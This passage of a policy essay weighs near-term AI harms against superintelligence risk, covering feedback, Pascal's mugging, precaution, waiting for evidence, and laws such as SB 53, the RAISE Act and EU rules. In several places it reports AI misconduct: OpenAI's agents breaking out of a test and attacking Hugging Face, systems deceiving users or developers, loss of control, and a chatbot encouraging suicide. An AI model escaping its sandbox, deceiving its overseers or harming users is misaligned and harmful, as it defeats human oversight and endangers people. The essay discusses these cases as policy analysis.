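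Present harms also have identifiable victims. A woman who loses her welfare payments because of a faulty program can name the office responsible, and the state owes her a remedy. Many people think the duty to stop wronging somebody is stronger than the duty to protect everybody from something that may never happen. This is a good argument about harms that governments cause themselves, but it is weaker when the choice is between two dangers that private companies create. And if a catastrophe happened in 2035, most of its victims would be people alive today rather than strangers from a distant future.

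The most practical argument for giving priority to near-term risks is that they provide better feedback. A regulator can compare the rate of wrongful decisions before and after a new rule, then keep the rule if it works and change it if it doesn't. She can't test a safeguard against superintelligence this way, because no superintelligence exists. Researchers can test whether existing systems deceive their users or escape from test environments, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave them a real case to study. But a method that controls today's systems might fail with a far more capable one. So if we spend the same amount on each risk, we should expect to waste more of the money spent on superintelligence. However, relying on feedback may lead officials who want measurable success to neglect harms that are hard to count.

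In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that there was no productive way to work on a problem so far off. The comparison was not unreasonable at the time, but overpopulation would happen slowly and visibly. Colonists would have decades between the first signs of crowding and a disaster. If an intelligence explosion is possible, people might have only months. And while nobody has yet gone to live on Mars, several companies are trying to build superintelligence and have already handed part of the work to AI.

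### Reasons to start early on superintelligence

The first argument for B is **irreversibility**. Governments usually learn from disasters, and aircraft are safe partly because investigators have studied so many crashes, but nobody could learn from human extinction. This is a strong reason to give such a catastrophe extra weight. Present harms can also be irreversible, as when someone dies after a chatbot encourages suicide, but other people survive and can change the rules.

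The argument from **long preparation** is that safeguards may take longer to develop than superintelligence takes to arrive. If safeguards need fifteen years and superintelligence arrives in ten, people should have started work five years ago. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and if it does arrive by then, fifteen years would already be too long. However, nobody knows how long the safeguards would take, and people who start too early can end up designing them for a different kind of AI from the one that gets built. Much of the early research assumed that programmers would write down an AI's goals explicitly. Part of that work no longer applied directly once the dominant systems were language models, which learn from large amounts of text.

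**Neglect** matters because the first researcher on a problem usually makes more difference than the thousandth. This argument was much stronger when one small institute in California did most of the research on AI safety. AI companies and governments now fund some of it, though far less than companies spend on making AI more capable. A problem may also be neglected because nobody can do anything useful about it. Critics of AI safety research say this is true of their target, since it is impossible to study a technology that doesn't exist. They are right about superintelligence itself, but less so about the AI systems likely to precede it.

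Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, answers the point about Mars with the example of an asteroid. If astronomers found a large one on course to hit Earth in several decades, nobody would say it was too soon to worry. The right time to start work depends on both when the danger will arrive and how long the solution will take.

Russell is right about timing, but his comparison assumes most of what an agnostic doubts. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit and test ways to change it, as NASA did in 2022 when it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably altered its path. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for superintelligence. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out another difference. An asteroid will arrive whatever people do, so it makes sense to ask for the probability of disaster if nobody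 acts. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable simply to sell it, so it is unclear what "if nobody acts" means for AI. Two experts may disagree about p only because they imagine different amounts of ordinary safety work.

A closer comparison would be a faint object that some astronomers think will hit Earth and others think is a smudge on the lens. Everyone could agree to pay for a better telescope, but they would still disagree about whether to build a rocket to deflect the object.

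### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Applied to AI, Pascal's wager starts from the premise that extinction would prevent the existence of everyone who might otherwise have lived, perhaps a hundred trillion people. Lowering its probability by one in a billion would then be worth 100,000 lives, more than most programmes against present harms could save. If the number of future people is large enough, any probability above zero justifies putting superintelligence first.

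Something is wrong with this reasoning, because it works for any sufficiently dreadful story. Yudkowsky named the problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic powers to kill a vast number of people if you refuse. However small a probability you give his threat, he can name enough victims to make paying worthwhile. Some philosophers reply that we may ignore probabilities below a certain threshold, and others that there is a limit to how much any outcome can count. Both replies have awkward consequences. Under the first, for instance, a factory could ignore 100,000 one-in-a-million dangers that together made it quite unsafe.

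Narayanan and Kapoor believe that this way of thinking strongly influences people in AI safety. But anyone who thinks that p is several per cent doesn't need the wager, just as a passenger doesn't need it to refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. At 5%, B averts 20 units, C 17 and A 10, although the catastrophe in the example is only 400 times as bad as the harm that A averts. Even without counting future generations, a 5% chance of everybody dying amounts to 400 million expected deaths.

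This defence is only as reliable as the 5% estimate. Someone whose range for p extends down to one in ten million can't use it at the low end, and if she funds B because the stakes are so high, the complaint about Pascal applies to her. The complaint can also apply to individual donors even if p is 5%, because one donor's cheque may lower p by less than one in a billion. Voters are in a similar position, and many vote because they think about what millions of people can achieve together.

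Narayanan and Kapoor object to larger probabilities, such as 1%, for a different reason: they think nobody has a sound method for estimating them. They accept that even a 1% risk of a catastrophe that killed billions of people would justify far more spending on prevention, and would be a reason to consider measures as drastic as stopping AI development. Their objection doesn't depend on infinite stakes, so calling the believers Pascalian doesn't help to decide who is right about the evidence.

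### When precautions do harm

Under the precautionary principle, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle doesn't specify how much to spend, and because the measures must be cost-effective, governments also have to consider what damage the measures themselves might do.

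Suppose now that B has a side effect: it restricts AI development, and the resulting delay to useful medicines does 15 units of harm. B then averts a net 400p − 15 units of harm. At the arithmetic mean, this is 35.2 units, still more than the 32.1 averted by C. If the minister instead puts the average value of p at 4.5%, B averts only 3 units and C averts 16. At 0.1%, B leaves the world 14.6 units worse off than doing nothing.

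A precaution might increase the risk it is supposed to reduce. If only careful countries restricted development, careless ones might build superintelligence first. If governments banned the open release of AI models, fewer independent researchers could look for dangerous faults in them, although open release also lets anyone remove a model's safeguards.

Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would probably raise the risk. A reader commenting on their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader was equally unsure that restrictions would help. The objection is fair, and it also applies to campaigners who treat every delay as obviously safe.

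Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that fit a range of estimates and would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible. A and C meet this standard, since they avert 10 and 7 units when p is zero, but B does not. The same reader suggested that a policy should also be helpful if the risk is high. A does very little in that case, so only C does reasonably well at both ends. That makes C attractive to a committee whose members disagree about p, but not necessarily the best choice, because at 25% it averts 43 fewer units than B. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, a product manager at Metaculus argues that probabilities can complement tools such as scenario planning. Probabilities would be useful here, since a minister can't tell what she gives up by choosing C without at least a rough idea of p.

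### When it pays to wait

Postponing the decision has value when an agnostic might learn something that would change her choice. Suppose the minister thinks p is either 0.1% or 25%, and that evidence will eventually show which. If p is 0.1%, she will fund A. If p is 25%, she will fund B, provided the evidence arrives in time. If the evidence arrives too late for B to work, she can only fund A.

| Her credence that p is 25% | Best choice now | Expected harm averted now | Expected harm averted by waiting, if the evidence is sure to be in time | Chance of timely evidence needed for waiting to pay |
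|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | B | 50.2 | 55 | about 89% |
| 6% | C | 10.2 | 15.4 | about 3.5% |

If she takes the danger seriously, she gains little by waiting and could lose a great deal, so she should wait only if she is nearly sure of a timely warning. If she is fairly sceptical, even a small chance of a warning is enough to justify waiting. Believers and sceptics can therefore agree about how likely a warning is and still disagree about whether to wait. The calculation makes waiting look better than it is, though, because it assumes that present harms do no extra damage during the delay.

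Waiting is worthwhile only if decisive evidence arrives while there is still time to act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge at the start of their essay that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. A two-year warning is too short if the safeguards take five years to build. Evidence can also arrive in time without being decisive. For example, if the pace of AI research doubled again, the minister would have good reason to expect AGI sooner, but she still wouldn't know whether it would be dangerous. A frightening accident might persuade her but not half her cabinet.

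Some evidence will exist only if somebody measures the systems, investigates the accidents and tries to make the safeguards fail. A minister who stops paying for this work while she waits may know no more in five years than she does now. She can postpone decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as a ban on large AI models, and still pay for the work. But she should decide in advance which results would make her act, and check that she would have them in time to act.

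## Laws and research programmes that rival views can share

In the minister's example, programme C did some good whether superintelligence was a grave danger or no danger. Researchers have been looking for real policies like this for years. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, listed three kinds of work that would serve both factions: persuading more AI researchers to care about the effects of what they build, technical research on safer design, and policy that covers both present and future systems. He thought this would achieve more than arguing about which kind of AI matters.

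### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue that people who worry about superintelligence should look at today's rules and partnerships, because these could affect how the world handles far more capable systems later. They also argue that people who worry about privacy or biased software could use the first group's forecasts and contingency plans.

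The first half of this argument is stronger because a regulator who has learned to inspect hiring software will not have to start from nothing when a more dangerous system appears. But a believer can accept that and still think direct work on superintelligence does more good per dollar. The second half depends on the forecasts having some value, and even 80,000 Hours found them unreliable.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object to the division itself. They think it runs together four questions, each of which is a matter of degree:

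- **Capabilities:** does the research concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** does it concern immediate effects or effects far in the future?
- **Certainty:** are the effects well understood or speculative?
- **Extremity:** does it cover harms of every size, or mainly the largest?

A biased lending program is a current system, but its impact is long-term if it entrenches inequality for generations. Researchers who divide AI risks into near-term and long-term can overlook such a case. They also misread one another. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume it would come soon.

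Clearing up a misunderstanding helps only if the two sides don't really disagree. Prunkl and Whittlestone admit that prioritising extreme harms conflicts with prioritising well-understood ones, and that this may be the main cause of the split. Two researchers who have placed each other correctly on all four scales may still compete for the same grant. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, expect disputes over probabilities to continue, and ask people to separate the evaluation of a particular risk from the politics of risk.

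Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, accept the disagreement and try to work around it. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People make one when they support the same rule without settling their different reasons for it. Such an agreement suits cases where the underlying dispute looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is their best-known example.

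They suggest four areas where this could work for AI: norms for publishing research that others might misuse, international rules on military AI, protection of public debate from AI-generated disinformation, and limits on opaque systems that steer people's behaviour. A bill limiting such systems, for example, could win support both from people who want to curb surveillance by today's companies and from people who fear that a future government will use these tools to fix its values permanently.

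Stix and Maas argue that unity helps, using two historical cases. A public quarrel in 2003 reduced nanotechnology to a caricature, whereas scientists who agreed on a few concrete goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty on missile defence. These cases are at most suggestive, because the superpowers had their own reasons to sign the treaty and nobody has counted the united communities that governments ignored.

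Stix and Maas acknowledge that agreements between groups with different aims can go wrong. For example, two groups might back licences for powerful AI models, one to reduce fraud and the other to slow the approach to superintelligence. If fraud falls, the first group will want to relax the rules just as the second wants to tighten them, and neither will have expected the conflict because they never discussed their reasons. An early deal can also cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to a better policy. And the groups may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which, unlike a certification scheme with named tests, doesn't commit them to anything specific.

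### Ordinary harms that add up

Another way to unite the camps is to treat their dangers as connected. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses "decisive" for the familiar scenario in which a superintelligence causes one abrupt catastrophe. In her "accumulative" alternative, which doesn't require a superintelligence, many smaller harms weaken institutions and infrastructure until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

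Her scenario is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, cheap connected devices have given criminals a way into homes and power grids, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, people who no longer believe officials cannot organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

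The danger comes from the connections, as some invented figures show. Suppose five systems, such as power, banking and health care, each have a 10% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same year is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. If instead the power grid fails with the same 10% probability, and each failure gives the next system a 50% chance of failing too, the chance that all five go down in that order is

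0.1 × 0.5⁴ = 0.00625

or 1 in 160. A regulator who studied each system alone would miss almost all of the risk.

But the answer depends almost entirely on the 50%, which nobody has measured. Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations to test her hypothesis but offers none, and her scenario assumes the worst in every area at once. She also has to explain why the collapse would be permanent, since people have rebuilt after earlier ones. She argues that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. This explains how a failure could become global, but not why recovery would be impossible, and the world did recover from the economic shock of COVID-19.

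Kasirzadeh's account gives people who fear extinction and people who fear disinformation a reason to care about each other's concerns, but it is less helpful for choosing between them. If any ordinary harm might contribute to a collapse, a regulator still needs to know which harms contribute most. She proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI, along with separate bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. The sector bodies would be useful even if her hypothesis were false.

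### What sceptics and believers signed together

Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that don't require a correct forecast. In "AI as Normal Technology" they recommend resilience, preparing society to cope with harms that it fails to predict or prevent. Their examples include better defences against cyberattacks, protection for whistleblowers, and accident reporting. They contrast this with non-proliferation, which tries to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organisations. They think that would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those few made a mistake.

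Resilience works best when damage comes in stages, so that people can learn from the first. It works poorly against a machine that defeats every defence at the first attempt. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect such a machine, so their policy depends more on their forecast than it appears to.

In 2025 they nevertheless agreed on a good deal with Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Three of the people involved had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* sets out the points of agreement.

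| Subject | Both sides accepted | They still disagreed about |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | It is unsolved, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would still work on superhuman AI |
| Critical systems | Current AI must not run nuclear weapons, data centres or governments on its own | Whether people might safely hand over important decisions later |
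| Automated AI research | Rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it | Whether automation would cause an intelligence explosion or stall for lack of real-world data |
| Use of AI | Its spread through the economy is generally good | How soon it could replace people in most jobs |

Both sides also wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test AI systems during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. Both made real concessions, since the "AI 2027" side might have insisted on more drastic measures and the sceptics might have dismissed the subject as a distraction.

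The agreement on facts was more fragile. Everyone thought "strong AGI" would probably not arrive before 2029, but the "AI 2027" team agreed "only barely", with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. By November 2026, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project expected the intelligence explosion in 2027. Audits still make sense on that forecast, but someone who expects the explosion so soon has much less reason to be satisfied with them.

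Both sides acknowledge that the deeper dispute remains unresolved. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues call their main disagreement with the sceptics "paradigmatic", and Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has a section on why middle ground is hard to find.

None of the signatories represented campaigners against biased or intrusive software, so an agreement between two schools of forecasters doesn't necessarily give those campaigners anything. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously too. But they think extreme positions on superintelligence undermine the governance of AI, and they want attention on who is accountable for AI.

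### Four measures in law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law is aimed at catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, such as by a biological weapon or a cyberattack. It identifies the models by the computing power used to train them, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

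If superintelligence came, reports would be most valuable as an early warning, but the California law doesn't cover every event that could provide one. A loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and an AI system's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. An event like that may fall outside the definition, although both believers and sceptics would want to know about it.

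Illinois adopted **independent audits** with SB 315, signed in July 2026. An outside auditor can check whether a company does what its safety plan promises. This is useful against fraud or cyberattacks today and would be at least as useful with a more dangerous system. But audits cover only the risks that the plan or the law covers, and they are no better than the available tests. The signatories of the 2025 statement expected AI systems to remain misaligned in ways that evaluations often miss.

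New York's legislature passed a strict version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that amendments bring it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban, the rule that would have required someone to judge how much future risk is too much. From January 2027, developers must publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them.

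The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and cover the widest range of harms. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents, including violations of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Only loss of control has much to do with superintelligence, and companies can test existing systems for it.

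| Measure | Near-term risks covered | Use if superintelligence came | Assumes it will come? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting (California) | Deadly accidents, weapons, major cyberattacks | Early warning, if harmless escapes count | No |
| Independent audits (Illinois) | Those in the plan or law being checked | Outside check on developers' claims | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same as California's | Faster reports and a standing office | No |
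| General-purpose rules (EU) | Also copyright, manipulation and violations of rights | Tests for loss of control | No |

None of the four measures, therefore, depends on superintelligence. The American ones are still an unequal bargain, because they unite people who fear a catastrophe from existing models with people who fear one from future models, but do little for a job applicant rejected by a biased program. The EU act also covers hiring software, which suggests one way to make the bargain fairer. A single law could contain both kinds of rule, so that people worried about catastrophe and people worried about bias would need each other's votes.

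### Where compromise fails

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on existential risk, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories include Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. These three presumably had different reasons for signing.

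That makes the statement an incompletely theorized agreement, with the vagueness that Stix and Maas warn about. If superintelligence is impossible, a ban on it does no harm in itself, but enforcing the ban would. Nobody knows which training run would produce superintelligence, so governments would have to restrict large models well before that point, which would also delay useful systems. An agnostic who would sign the statement may therefore oppose its enforcement. A general pause has the same problem more obviously, since it would delay useful systems from the first day.

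Competition between countries leaves more room for agreement. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China: a rival could win, the race could start a war, and humanity could lose control of the machines. Only the third requires something far more intelligent than people, so somebody who finds it absurd can still oppose letting AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

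Limits on open models divide people more sharply. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, nobody can recall the copies. Believers in superintelligence see an irreversible mistake, while Narayanan and Kapoor see more researchers finding faults and less power in the hands of a few companies. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they cite such limits as a policy that needs an especially good justification, because it burdens some people more than others. The EU has compromised by exempting open models from some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk, but this doesn't settle whether anyone may release a very dangerous model.

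Some spending also serves only one scenario. Research on supervising a machine smarter than its supervisors in every field has little use if no such machine appears, and repairing a faulty welfare program does almost nothing about superintelligence. Stix and Maas accept that some projects will matter to only one group. For these projects, a government has to resort to a decision rule, and some people will lose out.

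### The evidence dilemma and promises with a trigger

The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led for some thirty governments, named the timing problem the "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. Governments that act early on thin evidence may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while those that wait for strong evidence may act too late, because AI abilities can appear in sudden leaps. The report describes two ways to soften the dilemma. Governments and companies can tie particular safeguards to particular evidence of risk, or developers can be required to show that a model is safe before they release it.

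The first way suits people who disagree about superintelligence, because their disagreement makes a deal easier to reach without either side persuading the other. Suppose a company promises to stop training if its AI can do the work of its whole research staff. A sceptic can support the promise because he expects the company will never have to stop, and a believer can support it because she expects the promise to matter within two years.

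Companies have made such promises since September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk in advance, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

The record is mixed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and tighter limits on answers about weapons of mass destruction because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. This counts in favour of the method, since the company accepted the burden of these measures without waiting for proof. But when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it kept the safeguards that were light enough to allow a release and dropped its promise to pause if safeguards fell short, which might have prevented one. It argued that stopping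 alone made little sense while competitors carried on.

Events in later 2026 exposed two more weaknesses. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, so a safeguard that starts only when a model goes on sale would have come too late. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's evidence about the pace of its research, and a trigger for stopping is of limited use to the public if only the company that would have to stop can see the measurements.

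A legislature could write the threshold into law and have independent auditors take the measurement. Sceptics and believers would have to agree on a number. A believer might want a halt if the pace of AI research doubled. A sceptic could reply that research has sped up before without an intelligence explosion, and ask for a tenfold increase. The believer would expect it to be too late to stop by then.
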